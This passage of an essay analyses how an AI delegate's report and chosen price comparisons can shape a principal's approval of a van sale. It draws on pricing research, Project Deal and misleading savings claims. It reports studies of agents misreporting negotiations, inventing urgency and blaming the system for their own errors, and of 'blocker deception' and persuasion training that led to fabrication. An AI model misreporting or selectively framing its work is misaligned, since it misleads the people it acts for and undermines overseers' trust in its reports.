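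A human delegate's view of a fair price could plausibly also depend on what the delegate is earning. Ackert and colleagues first confirmed that students setting prices for themselves asked more for a mug than they would pay for one. Other students then set prices at which people in another room would trade, and kept their own payment whatever they decided. When these price-setters had received $20 in cash, the gap between buying and selling prices vanished. When they had received a mug and $10, the gap reversed, with lower prices for sellers than for buyers. The researchers suspect that the price-setters were comparing their own earnings with those of the people they were deciding for. Each version had only a few sessions, so the reversal may not be reliable.

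Detachment is a problem if the delegate does not realise how the owner feels. Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein found that people without mugs underestimated how much mug owners would ask for theirs. In a later experiment, buyers' agents still made offers that were too low, even though they earned more if they judged owners' selling prices well. If a seller's delegate makes the same error, it will expect the owner to be happy with a price that she would have refused.

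Language models learn from human writing, which includes many owners who refuse to sell for less than they paid. An AI delegate might reproduce that reluctance even though it doesn't own the van and has no purchase price to recover. This may be particularly likely if it is instructed to bargain as the owner would. Experiments on human delegates cannot establish whether AI delegates do this.

### The van and its $12,000 price

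Suppose the owner told her delegate to sell the van this month, to a reliable buyer, for more than the other buyer's $8,000. She did not mention the $12,000. The delegate sells for $9,000 and meets every goal she stated. When she compares the price with the $12,000, she sees a loss of $3,000, which the simplified scoring doubles to −6,000. Adding the $1,000 she got above her walk-away point gives a total score of −5,000.

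The delegate may have corrected a bias. No buyer can change what she paid for the van, and similar vans sell for $9,200. If she had bargained for herself, she might have asked for $10,000 or more, waited for weeks and then taken the $8,000. She also got years of driving for the $3,000 shortfall. If she had the van for five years, it cost her $600 a year, which she might have considered cheap for a lease.

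On the other reading, the delegate missed something the principal cared about. Perhaps she built the shelves in the back herself, and would rather have kept the van than sold it for less than $9,500. By her own valuation, the sale then left her $500 worse off, and her instructions were incomplete. Kahneman and colleagues think the gap between buyers' and sellers' valuations reflects "a true difference in preferences", so they would not call hers a mistake.

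The rival explanations of the endowment effect lead to different judgments of the sale. If the owner would have named a high minimum only out of a habit of haggling, the delegate did well to sell. If she thinks $9,000 is a bad deal because she remembers last year's prices, seeing recent sale prices may change her mind. If she is attached to the van, the delegate should have asked about it. The hardest case is if she dislikes selling for less than she paid, because avoiding that loss brings her no practical benefit, and whether such feelings should count is partly an ethical question.

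A delegate could learn more by asking her before the sale to imagine that she owned no van and could have either $9,000 or a van just like hers. If she would take the money but refuse to sell her own van at that price, she is like the mug sellers, and the delegate can ask what she would miss. If she mentions the $12,000 instead, it can ask whether she would turn down $9,000 and risk ending up with $8,000. Her answers may not reveal all her reasons. Few of the estate agents in Tucson recognised that the list price had influenced them. Asking before the sale still helps because she can decide to keep the van, whereas after the buyer has taken it the delegate can change only how she sees the price.

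## How an AI delegate's report can change endorsement

After an AI delegate has sold a van for its owner, it can influence her opinion of the sale only through its report. The delegate could truthfully compare the price with several figures, such as the opening offer and the price of similar vans, and it mentions one or two of them. If the owner has no firm comparison of her own, she judges the price against the figures in the report.

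In experiments by Galinsky and colleagues and by Schaerer and colleagues, a reminder or a single question changed people's satisfaction with a price. These results support the last part of this account, but the participants were bargaining for themselves or imagining that they were. No published experiment appears to have given human principals the same finished deal from an AI delegate and varied only the comparison in its report, so the evidence for the whole process is indirect.

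### The $9,500 threshold

Under the simplified scoring, the owner's endorsement could depend on which comparison the delegate chooses to report. For a reference point r above $9,000, her score is 1,000 − 2(r − 9,000), which reaches zero when r is $9,500. If she adopts a single comparison from the report as her reference point, she will endorse the sale if that figure is below $9,500 and reject it if it is above.

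The threshold depends on λ, how heavily she weighs losses. It is $9,000 + $1,000/λ, which gives $9,763 with the λ of 1.31 from the review of lotteries and $9,444 with the 2.25 from the 1992 formula. It also depends on how good the deal is. If the van had sold for $8,200, only $200 above the walk-away point, the threshold would be $8,300 with a λ of 2, and she would not endorse the deal if the delegate mentioned the market price.

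Of the five comparisons in the van case, only the $10,000 target and the $12,000 the principal once paid are above the threshold. She already knows both, so the delegate cannot hide them and can only make another comparison more prominent. Leaving a figure out has more effect when the principal does not know it. If similar vans had sold for $9,800 instead of $9,200, that comparison would score −600, and a delegate that mentioned only the opening offer would be concealing a poor price.

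### False, selected, full and bare reports

A delegate could lie about a comparison, choose a true one that is favourable, list all the comparisons, or give only the price. The table shows how each report might affect the owner.

| Report | Content | Comparison the owner uses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Similar vans sell for $8,600 | $8,600 | +1,400 |
| Selected | The buyer opened at $7,500 | $7,500 | +2,500 |
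| Full | All five comparisons | All five, with equal weight | −180 |
| Bare | The van sold for $9,000 | Her target of $10,000 | −1,000 |

The selected report scores higher than the lie, so this delegate has no reason to lie. The owner could expose the lie by looking at a few advertisements, but checking the selected report would only confirm it. Human agents have a legal duty that may cover such selective reporting. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain for a user, cites the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law, under which an agent must be loyal and candid. But it is hard to say when a true but partial report stops being candid, because every short report leaves something out, and a delegate might mention the opening offer simply because it seemed informative.

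The delegate must also choose which figures to include in a full report. If it left out the $12,000 as irrelevant, the score with equal weights would rise from −180 to +1,025. The bare report avoids such choices, but the owner is then left to compare the price with whatever figure she remembers, probably the target in her own instructions. She may then reject a price that was close to the market.

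The order of a full report may matter as well. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 Americans to imagine buying four products for a friend. Participants read the seller's description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, in either order. They rated the product on five-point scales after each stage. The researchers had rewritten Amazon's summaries so that the positive and negative versions covered the same features.

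On average, attitudes moved 0.64 points towards the summary. In the researchers' regression, a negative summary moved attitudes by about 1.5 points when people read it before the reviews and 0.6 when they read it afterwards. A positive summary moved them by only about 0.3 points when read before and 0.2 when read after, perhaps because the seller's description had already given people a good opinion. The actual reviews had about the same influence whether people read them before or after the summary. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even when the summaries had influenced them more.

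By analogy, an owner who read a favourable summary first might still change her mind if she then read the messages between the delegate and the buyer, though few owners will read them. Negative summaries had a stronger effect than positive ones, and de Dreu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in the effect of an opponent's talk. But the participants who read the summaries were judging the quality of a camera or a dog leash, and people may react differently to a report on a price.

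More information does not reliably remove the effect of a frame. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), students could open cards with further information before making risky choices described as gains or losses. The wording made a difference of 19 percentage points when they opened no more than one card, and no clear difference when they opened more. However, the students decided how many cards to open, and those who opened more may have been less susceptible to wording anyway. The researchers set the card limit for the language models. Access to cards narrowed the gap between the two wordings in most models, but brought it within 10 points in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and card limit. The wording still swayed the model in 10 combinations, and the other 6 were inconclusive.

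### Summaries that change their source

A delegate's report summarises a negotiation, and language models sometimes change the tone of a text when they summarise it. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) found that summaries had a different sentiment from their source in 26.42 per cent of cases, averaged across the models tested, although nobody had asked the models to make the text sound better or worse.

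The same team tested the effect on 70 people, who read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 84 per cent of those who read the summaries said they would buy the product, compared with 52 per cent of those who read the originals. This is a difference of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62 per cent, although the university describes it as "32 per cent more likely". The researchers chose examples in which the summary changed the tone drastically, such as from negative to positive, so a typical summary would probably have a smaller effect.

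AI summaries can sound either less positive or more positive than their sources. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, found that the most common change in summaries of product reviews was from positive to neutral. This occurred in 6 to 7 per cent of summaries by three of the models and 21 per cent of those by the fourth. *Soft Deception by Design*, a presentation on AI summaries of hotel reviews, reports that the summaries' sentiment was 0.23 higher than that of the reviews on average, and up to 0.45 higher for low-quality hotels. A delegate with the same tendency would exaggerate the quality of a deal most when the deal was poor.

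The two studies may disagree because condensing one customer's opinion is a different task from combining hundreds. Reporting on a negotiation is different again, since the model is describing its own work. Models that write better do not seem to frame less. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) found more framing in news summaries by large models such as GPT-4 than in those by small models, although some of the small models wrote so badly that any framing would have been hard to detect.

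A report can also leave out what went wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's models, has a section headed "Blocker Deception", where a blocker is an obstacle to an agent's work. In the van sale, the blocker might be a listing site that rejected the delegate's advertisement. If the owner knew that only two buyers had seen the van, she might think the delegate did well to get $9,000, or that she should have advertised the van herself.

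The principal could ask a second AI model whether the deal was good, but its answer may depend on how the delegate worded its report. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested models on 6,644 decisions, each worded in three ways (neutrally, as a gain and as a loss) with identical probabilities. The recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4 per cent of cases. Most of these differences were shifts from "yes" to "uncertain" or from "uncertain" to "no" when the wording changed from gain to loss, and complete reversals were uncommon. A second model that read a favourable report might therefore fail to raise a doubt that it would have raised if the same facts had been worded differently.

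### Agents that misreport a negotiation

Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, studied what AI agents tell the people they represent. They ran 11,200 simulated negotiations in a test framework called PRESENT, with eight language models and seven games, such as splitting $100 or selling a used car. In half the runs, the agent had only a written description of what its user wanted. In the other half, another language model played the user. The agent could consult this user before and during the bargaining and needed the user's consent to close a deal.

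In 14.3 per cent of the runs with a user, the agent misreported the negotiation, claimed to have done something it had not done, or invented a reason to hurry. Misreporting alone occurred in 13.0 per cent. The rate ranged from 1.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46.0 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Pan and colleagues count a message as misreporting if it contradicts the record of the negotiation or omits an important alternative. Such an omission is close to a selected report, but the 13.0 per cent also includes plain falsehoods. Their definition might not cover a delegate that gave the van's true opening offer but left out the market price.

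In one run, the other side offered the user two hats, but the agent told the user the offer was two hats and a ball. The user approved. The agent then recognized its mistake in its private reasoning, but its next message blamed the system for the discrepancy. The user refused the deal because the software had attached the exact terms to the request for consent. Attaching the terms protects a principal from a false account of the deal, but not from a comparison that makes the deal look good. In another run, an agent urged its user to accept a price by claiming that the seller would not go lower, although the seller had never said so. A principal who believed such a claim would misjudge what else she could have got.

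It is unclear why the agents misreported deals. Misreporting had almost no correlation with the user's payout (r = 0.03), so it was not a way of getting better terms. In a test with four of the models, removing the request for consent cut misconduct towards users from 13.4 to 4.3 per cent. This may be because agents misreport to win consent, or because the request is one of the main occasions when an agent describes a deal, so removing it leaves fewer opportunities for any kind of mistake. Letting users read the whole negotiation made no clear difference (13.9 per cent).

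Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classified the transcripts, so the rates depend on its judgment. Its labels agreed fairly well with one researcher's on a sample of 20 negotiations. The users were also language models, which is a more serious limit for the question of endorsement. PRESENT shows that some agents give their users a wrong picture of a negotiation, but it does not measure whether the errors made deals look better than they were, or how a person would have reacted to the errors.

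### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used human principals and real goods. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 of its San Francisco employees and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. AI agents then traded for them on the company's Slack for a week without consulting them again. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals totaling just over $4,000.

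Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, including the real one, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants did not know that the model varied. For the same item, Opus agents sold for $2.68 more on average than Haiku agents and bought for $2.45 less, in a market where the mean price was $20.05. An Opus agent sold a broken bicycle for $65 in one run, and a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another. Opus users also completed about two more deals each.

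The participants' ratings barely reflected these differences. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction was 0.217 points higher with Opus, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.378). Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one of the mixed runs and Haiku in the other, and ranked what they had bought and sold in each. Seventeen preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run, a split that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.345).

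Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. The data fit that conclusion but do not establish it. Judging from the p-value, the effect on satisfaction could be anything from a fall of about 0.3 to a rise of about 0.7. The true share of people who would prefer the Opus run could be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent. The fairness averages are less informative than they look, because deals that were unfair in opposite directions would also average near 4. Only 52 of the 69 participants finished the survey.

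People may also have noticed the difference and not cared. A loss of $2.68 on a $20 item is easy to ignore, but the same proportion of the van's price would be about $1,200. A participant who ranked a whole set of purchases might also reasonably prefer a snowboard at a poor price to a bargain she had no use for.

Project Deal cannot show that a report changes endorsement, because it did not vary the reference point and its agents did not compete to present their results favourably. Participants all saw the results of all four runs before they rated them, so they had the same kind of comparisons, and more of them than most principals get. The experiment does show that clear differences in price need not produce clear differences in ratings, even when people can compare the outcomes. If a principal's opinion depends so weakly on the price, a delegate's description could influence it more.

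### Lowering the target in advance

A delegate can also influence the comparison before it starts bargaining. Suppose the owner says she hopes for $10,000, and the delegate replies that $9,000 would be a good result. If she adopts $9,000 as her target, a sale at that price scores 0 instead of −1,000. The later report doesn't need to be selective, because the delegate can truthfully write that it met her target.

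A lower target may also lead to a lower price, since negotiators who focus on ambitious targets tend to get better terms. Suppose the price falls by c dollars for every dollar taken off the target. As long as the price stays below the target, each dollar taken off changes the owner's score by 2 − 3c, so her score rises whenever c is less than two thirds, even though she receives less money.

Project Deal gives a very rough idea of c. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively had asking prices about $26 higher than other sellers' and sold their items for about $6 more. Almost all of the $6 came from the higher asking prices, which puts c slightly above 0.2. The true effect may be smaller, because those sellers may have owned better things. If c is 0.2 for the van, lowering the target by $1,000 costs the owner $200. The van sells for $8,800 against a target of $9,000, and the score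 is 800 − 400 = +400. She endorses $8,800, though she would have rejected $9,000 if the delegate had not lowered her target.

A delegate that lowers its principal's target may still be giving good advice. An owner who insists on $10,000 when similar vans sell for about $9,200 may end up with no sale. Conversations before the bargaining can also help in other ways. In PRESENT, users' payouts were 13.7 per cent higher when they took part throughout and 7.0 per cent higher when they gave substantive guidance only at the start. Pan and colleagues did not examine whether agents talked users into expecting less.

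An owner can hardly tell from a single sale whether a delegate is being honestly cautious or lowering expectations to make itself look good. The company that runs the delegate could, because it sees thousands of sales. If the delegate keeps predicting $8,500 for vans that it then sells for $9,000, its predictions are too low, whatever the reason.

### Delegates that depend on approval

The owner's endorsement may matter to the delegate's developer as well as to her, because the developer might train its model on users' ratings and users choose whether to employ the delegate again. If the delegate also chooses what to compare the sale price with, the price it needs for her approval varies widely with that choice. The table gives the price above which she endorses the sale, using the same scoring as before.

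| Comparison the owner adopts | She endorses any price above |
|---|---|
| Buyer's opening offer, $7,500 | $7,750 |
| Other buyer's offer, $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Market price, $9,200 | $8,800 |
| Target, $10,000 | $9,333 |
| Price she once paid, $12,000 | $10,667 |

A delegate that mentions the opening offer can get the owner to endorse a price almost $1,600 lower than she would if it reminded her of her target. That lower price is even below the $8,000 the other buyer offered, although an owner who remembered that offer would probably object. Her approval is therefore weak evidence of how well the delegate bargained. A developer who rewarded approval would train the model to write persuasive reports as much as to get good prices.

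Experiments on persuasion suggest that this risk is real. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained language models with a reward that depended only on how far they shifted people's or models' beliefs, whether by honest or dishonest methods, and found substantially more misaligned behaviour, including fabrication. It also found that clearer guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward that took honesty into account could improve both conduct and persuasiveness. Developers may therefore be able to build a delegate that is both truthful and liked by users.

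Ordinary training on people's preferences can create a milder form of the same incentive. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that models learn to endorse what users say when raters reward affirmation, and notes that OpenAI had to withdraw updates that made its models too flattering. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) includes a rubric that illustrates what such a reward could look like. To suppress the value of realistic expectations, the rubric tells the grader to prefer answers that "frame situations in the most favorable light" and to penalise those that dwell on obstacles. A delegate trained on it would have an incentive to mention the $7,500 and leave out the $10,000. However, the rubric is a research tool and does not show how any company trains its negotiating agents.

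Repeat business might keep a delegate honest if principals learn how good their deals were. An owner who later learns that her neighbour's van sold for $10,500 may not use the delegate again. But many principals never get this information, and people do not always choose the arrangement that gives them the best terms. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, describe an experiment in which more than 200 people preferred an AI advisor, which left them in control, although they did better when an AI delegate negotiated for them.

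### Higher satisfaction at the same price

Yang and Nyarko's own experiment comes closer to measuring satisfaction at a fixed price. Pairs of Americans negotiated the sale of a web domain by online chat. In one condition, their agreement was final. In the other, an AI system based on GPT-4.1 interviewed each side in confidence after they had agreed, then proposed a revised agreement. The revision replaced the original only if both sides accepted it. The system represented neither side, so it was a mediator rather than a delegate.

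Both sides accepted the proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. Satisfaction with the final agreement averaged 5.64 out of 7 among people who had the AI's help and 4.90 among those who did not, a difference of 0.74 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.38 to 1.11). The AI kept the original price in 73 pairs and lowered it in the other two. Every proposal included other terms, most often about payment timing and who would handle the transfer. Before the AI's proposal, only 16 per cent of these pairs had written anything under "other terms", and some of those entries just restated the price.

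Satisfaction may have risen because the new terms improved the agreements. A buyer with an upcoming product launch, for example, gains from a fixed transfer date, and people had little reason to accept a proposal that made them worse off. Wishes that the agreements had not covered, such as public recognition for the seller, also came up in the interviews.

But the first agreement also gave people a new reference point. Someone who received a revised proposal could compare it with the deal she already had and see only additions, while someone who received no revision could compare her deal only with her hopes or instructions. A small improvement could then have a large effect. Suppose a mediator got the van's buyer to collect the van, saving the owner a $50 trip. Measured against her $10,000 target, her score would rise from −1,000 to −850. If she compared the new deal with the old one, her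 score would be +1,100. Of that 2,100-point rise, the trip accounts for 150 points and the change of reference point for the other 1,950.

Better terms probably don't explain all of the increase in satisfaction. Satisfaction with the negotiation process rose by 0.64, nearly as much as satisfaction with the agreement, which suggests that people also liked being interviewed. They did not find the agreements any clearer or easier to carry out (6.21 compared with 6.17), though the AI had added deadlines and instructions for the transfer. Those ratings, however, were already near the top of the scale and had little room to rise. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that the extra attention, a wish to please the researchers and the presentation of the offer as a "win-win" may have contributed.

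They asked about satisfaction immediately, before anyone could find out whether the new terms were useful, and the scenario had no objective score for the non-price terms. A further experiment could give some pairs the full revised terms as their only agreement. If those pairs were as satisfied as people who received the terms as a revision, the terms would more likely explain the 0.74. If they were less satisfied, part of the 0.74 would come from having a poorer agreement to compare with, or from the experience of receiving a proposal.

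## Claimed savings in shops, medical bills and bill negotiation

Some businesses profit from choosing what customers compare a price with. A shop can print a higher former price beside the current one, and a health insurer can compare what it paid a doctor with what the doctor charged. Data from these markets show what can happen when a business earns more by choosing a comparison that makes the deal look better.

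### The pleasure of a bargain

Thaler (1985), in *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice*, split the value of a purchase into two parts. *Acquisition utility* depends on what the thing is worth to the buyer compared with its price. *Transaction utility* depends on how the price compares with a reference price, usually one she expects or considers fair. Without curvature or loss aversion, the total is:

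(value to her − price) + (reference price − price).

The van's score has the same two parts, with the signs reversed because the owner is selling.

Suppose a coffee machine costs $100 and is worth $90 to a shopper. If she has no other price in mind, the total is −10 and she leaves it in the shop. If the label gives a former price of $150, transaction utility adds 50 and the total rises to +40. She buys the machine, paying more than it is worth to her. Thaler also describes a version in which transaction utility has its own weight, and here any weight above 0.2 makes her buy. That weight describes how strongly bargains influence her, whereas π concerns how much such feelings should count towards her real interest.

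Thaler asked regular beer drinkers to imagine lying on a hot beach while a friend went to buy them a bottle of their favourite beer. They named the highest price they would pay. The median was $2.65 if the beer came from a fancy hotel and $1.50 if it came from a run-down grocery store, though they would drink the same beer in the same place. Thaler argues that people expect a hotel to charge more, so $2.50 seems normal there and outrageous in the grocery store.

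Discounts in real shops are harder to interpret. Huang (2018), in *Transaction Utility and Consumer Choice*, points out that buyers may treat a high reference price as a sign of quality. The $150 could convince the shopper that the coffee machine is worth $110 to her, so she would buy it without caring about the bargain. She might also expect the price to go back up, which is a sensible reason to buy now.

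In an experiment in Huang's *Thrill of the Deal* (2018), the original price did not affect what participants earned from a purchase. Participants were still more likely to buy when the original price was above the selling price, and less likely when it was below, than when they saw no original price. They responded to the original price even when they could see their potential earnings before deciding. So a bargain can attract people for its own sake, though the experiment does not show how much of a shop's extra sales come from this.

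A saving may also please people more when it is shown separately from the price. Thaler uses this idea to explain why car makers offered rebates instead of lower prices, even though buyers had to pay sales tax on the rebate. One manufacturer told him that about a third of its customers chose to have the rebate sent as a separate cheque. A "you saved" line on a bill separates the gain in much the same way.

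### Price rises that look like discounts

Some Amazon sellers have made a price increase look like a discount by displaying a higher list price at the same time. *Framing Price Increase as Discount*, which tracked several product categories for 13 months, found that the practice was common and that sellers who used it earned more per sale and sold more. According to the University of Florida (2022), sellers had done this at some point with more than a quarter of the vacuum cleaners on the site. Buyers paid 23 per cent more on average than they would have a day earlier. The price fell again and the list price disappeared within days.

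Thaler's formula shows how a price rise can attract buyers. Suppose a vacuum cleaner costs $100 one day and $123 the next, when a list price of $150 appears beside it. The buyer pays $23 more but feels a gain of $27 relative to the list price, so the total value of the purchase to the buyer is $4 higher than the day before. A buyer who remembered the earlier price would feel a loss of $23 instead of the $27 gain.

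The sellers chose when to raise their prices, which makes it harder to rule out that demand was already growing. Most of the data come from 2017, so the practice may be more or less common now.

### Fees that depend on the saving

A negotiator's pay can also depend on the reference point. Under a savings-based fee, the negotiator charges a share s of the gap between the original bill B and the agreed price p, so the client pays p + s(B − p) in total. If the original bill is a dollar higher and the agreed price is the same, the reported saving rises by a dollar and the client pays s dollars more. The table assumes that s is 30 per cent.

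| Original bill | Agreed price | Reported saving | Fee | Client's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 | $900 | $2,900 |
| $10,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 | $2,400 | $4,400 |
| $20,000 | $2,000 | $18,000 | $5,400 | $7,400 |

The total cost is always below the original bill, so a client who compares the two will see a gain. But if other clients pay $4,000 in total for the same service, only the client in the top row has done well.

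Many American employers pay for their workers' medical care themselves and hire an insurance company to run the plan, which makes the employer a principal and the insurer its delegate. When a worker sees a doctor outside the plan's network, the insurer has no agreed rate with that doctor. The insurer often consults MultiPlan, a data company that usually recommends paying less than the bill. The New York Times' *Insurers reap hidden fees by slashing payments. You may get the bill* (2024) reports that the insurer and MultiPlan often both charge the employer a percentage of the difference.

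These fees can exceed what the doctor gets. Cigna collected $4.47 million from employers for processing claims from eight addiction-treatment centres in California, while the centres received $2.56 million. If the fee is 30 per cent of the difference between the bill and the payment, it exceeds the payment whenever the payment is below about 23 per cent of the bill. Beinsure's *Cigna sued over out-of-network addiction treatment payments* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which ten treatment providers allege that Cigna paid 16.42 per cent of covered charges while collecting fees tied to the reductions. At the assumed 30 per cent, the providers would receive about $16 of every $100 billed, and the fee would be about $25.

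When an insurer's fee is a percentage of the amount it cuts from bills, lower bills should help the employer but reduce the fee. UnitedHealth, which charged such fees, expected out-of-network charges to rise by 8 per cent in the first four months of 2019, but they fell by 7 per cent. The Capitol Forum (2022), which covered trial testimony by three of the company's executives, reports that the fall created a revenue problem. An insurer cannot simply raise the bills to increase its fee, because doctors and hospitals set them, but it can more easily lower the payment.

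A lower payment also saves the employer money, but the patient may have to pay the rest of the bill. UnitedHealthcare set the payment for one woman's surgery at $5,449.27, which left her with a bill of more than $100,000. Another patient's insurer put "you saved" beside thousands of dollars that she still had to pay for fertility treatment. The provider had charged the amount used as the reference point, but she did not receive the saving. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that lower payments save insured workers money on average but expose patients to the risk of a larger bill.

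The companies told The New York Times that they protect employers from overcharging. Cigna said some out-of-network providers had tried to charge up to 1,904 per cent of what they charge Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. UnitedHealthcare said the fees are standard in the industry and that employers negotiate and accept them. Cigna said its fee was transparent to clients, did not influence payments, and did not apply when a provider billed the patient for the balance.

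If overcharging is as common as the companies claim, employers have good reason to want a negotiator. But an inflated bill is a poor basis for calculating the negotiator's fee. Overcharging also doesn't explain every reduction. A therapist in rural Virginia charged the rate the state pays for patients on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. An Aetna subsidiary used MultiPlan's calculations to justify paying less than half of that rate.

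Emerson (2026) reports in *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth* that six employers have since sued the company, alleging undisclosed fees and improper claim approvals. An employer that does not know the full fee cannot subtract it from the reported saving. A separate complaint alleges that MultiPlan and about two dozen insurers and plan administrators suppressed payments to providers (Romero, *New lawsuit accuses MultiPlan, insurers of out-of-network pricing "cartel"*, 2026). These are allegations, and the insurers' fees could be excessive even if the antitrust claim fails.

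### Negotiating household bills

Some services that negotiate phone, internet or medical bills for consumers charge a share of the savings, and an AI agent can do the negotiating. Suppose a customer pays $90 a month for internet access and a service gets the price down to $75. She saves $180 over a year, and a 40 per cent fee comes to $72. If the provider had already announced a rise to $110, the service could measure the saving from that price instead, report $420 and charge $168 for the same new price. If new customers pay $60, she still pays $180 a year more than they do, before the fee.

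She may still be better off using the service. An AI agent can make it worthwhile to negotiate bills too small for a human negotiator, and she might never have called the provider herself. But an agent that chooses which comparison to report, as in the van case, could also influence its own fee.

The same fee could make the van's owner worse off. Suppose her delegate earns 20 per cent of whatever it gets above the buyer's opening offer. If the buyer opens at $7,500 and pays $9,000, the fee is $300 and she keeps $8,700. Under the rough estimate used earlier, a buyer who opened at $6,500 would pay $8,800, so the fee would be $460 and she would keep $8,340. The delegate would earn more from the worse sale, which would give it a reason to invite low opening offers. If the fee were instead 20 per cent of everything above the other buyer's firm offer of $8,000, the delegate would earn $200 from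 the better sale and $160 from the worse one.

### Rules on reference prices

American and European rules are mainly meant to stop sellers from inventing a former price or exaggerating what others charge. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out its position in the *Guides Against Deceptive Pricing* (1967), which were still in Part 233 of the federal trade regulations in July 2026. Under the guides, a former price is legitimate if the seller genuinely offered the product at that price, regularly and for a "reasonably substantial period of time", even if nobody bought it.

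The guides give an example of deceptive pricing in which a retailer who normally sells a pen for $7.50 asks $10 for a few days, expecting to sell few or none, and then advertises it as "Were $10, Now Only $7.50!" He may advertise that the pen sells for $10 elsewhere if several of the main shops in the area regularly charge that, but he may not use $15 as the comparison if only a few small suburban shops charge it. He may also compare his price with the manufacturer's list price if shops in the area make substantial sales at that price.

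The guides have done little to stop invented prices. The FTC stopped enforcing them about fifty years ago, partly because it believed competition would drive out deception, but invented prices became more common (Staelin, Urbany and Ngwe, 2023, *Competition and the Regulation of Fictitious Pricing*).

The European Union sets a more exact test. Since 2022, Article 6a of the Price Indication Directive has required a shop that announces a price reduction to use its lowest price of at least the previous 30 days as the reference. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-330/23* (2024) concerned Aldi Süd, a German discount supermarket that advertised bananas at €1.29 beside their last price of €1.69. Euronews (2024) reports that Aldi claimed a 23 per cent cut. The advertisement also gave the lowest price of the previous 30 days, which was €1.29.

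The Court ruled that the shop must calculate an announced reduction from that lowest price. On this basis, the bananas were not reduced at all. The same rule applies to slogans that stress a good price, such as Aldi's "price highlight". Aldi had already disclosed the lowest price, but the ruling means that a shop cannot comply by printing that figure next to a more flattering comparison.

In the EU, the vacuum cleaner's seller could not announce $123 as a reduction, because the lowest recent price was $100. Under the American guides, the $150 list price might be legitimate if enough shops charged it. Jinhong Xie, one of the researchers who studied the Amazon sellers, told INFORMS, an operations research association, that current regulations focus on whether a list price is true, while these sellers mislead buyers by choosing when to display it.

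The EU rule has gaps too. A shop can charge $10 for a pen for 30 days, cut the price to $7.50, advertise the reduction, and repeat this several times a year. It can also use comparisons other than its own earlier price. In its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks the EU to allow comparisons only with the shop's lowest price in the previous 30 days. That would make comparisons easier to police but would also ban some useful ones, such as those with a competitor's current price.

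Both systems may change. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) proposed new rules on manipulative online design and unfair price-related marketing. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover for some widespread infringements. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions.

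According to the FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (August 2026), a shop may deceive a customer if it raises her price because of her income while she reasonably believes she is getting a discount for her past purchases. She is wrong about what the shop would have charged someone else, and there is no false former price for her to check.

### True comparisons that do not help the buyer

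A seller can follow these rules and still choose a comparison that doesn't help the buyer much. Suppose a shop charged $150 for the coffee machine for two months and now sells it for $100, while the shop next door charges $80. The advertised saving of $50 is true, and the shopper could verify it from old advertisements. But to decide where to buy, she needs to know about the $80 price, which the first shop has no reason to mention. Rules against false reference prices make advertisements more reliable about past prices, but she still has to look for a better offer herself.

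A negotiated bill is harder to check because the client may be unable to find out what others paid. The EU's 30-day rule applies to price reductions that traders announce, so it would not help the van's owner judge her delegate's report on a one-off sale. Broader EU law on unfair commercial practices covers misleading omissions before, during and after a transaction, and the Commission's proposal would keep that protection. A company that provides consumers with an AI delegate might therefore be liable for leaving an important comparison out of a report, though it is less clear which comparisons would count as important.

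Regulators can also take the choice of comparison away from the party that profits from it. In 2009, New York's attorney general concluded after an investigation that insurers had been underpaying out-of-network claims by using data from Ingenix, a UnitedHealth subsidiary. UnitedHealth agreed to pay $350 million, and the large insurers agreed to use a non-profit database instead. The agreements required this for only five years, and many of those insurers now rely on MultiPlan.

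## Whether a verdict that depends on the reference point is a mistake

Rules against invented prices are based on the idea that a comparison can lead a customer to judge a deal wrongly, which is easy to accept when the comparison is false. The van's owner has only true comparisons, but under the simplified scoring she approves of $9,000 when she compares it with the $7,500 opening offer and rejects it when she compares it with her $10,000 target. Psychologists, economists and philosophers disagree about whether judging a deal this way is a mistake.

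### Same terms, same verdict

The argument for calling a change of verdict a mistake is that a verdict on a deal should depend only on the deal's consequences. The sale brings the owner $9,000 whichever comparison she reads, so the consequences for her are the same and her verdict should be too. If it changes, at least one of her two verdicts is wrong.

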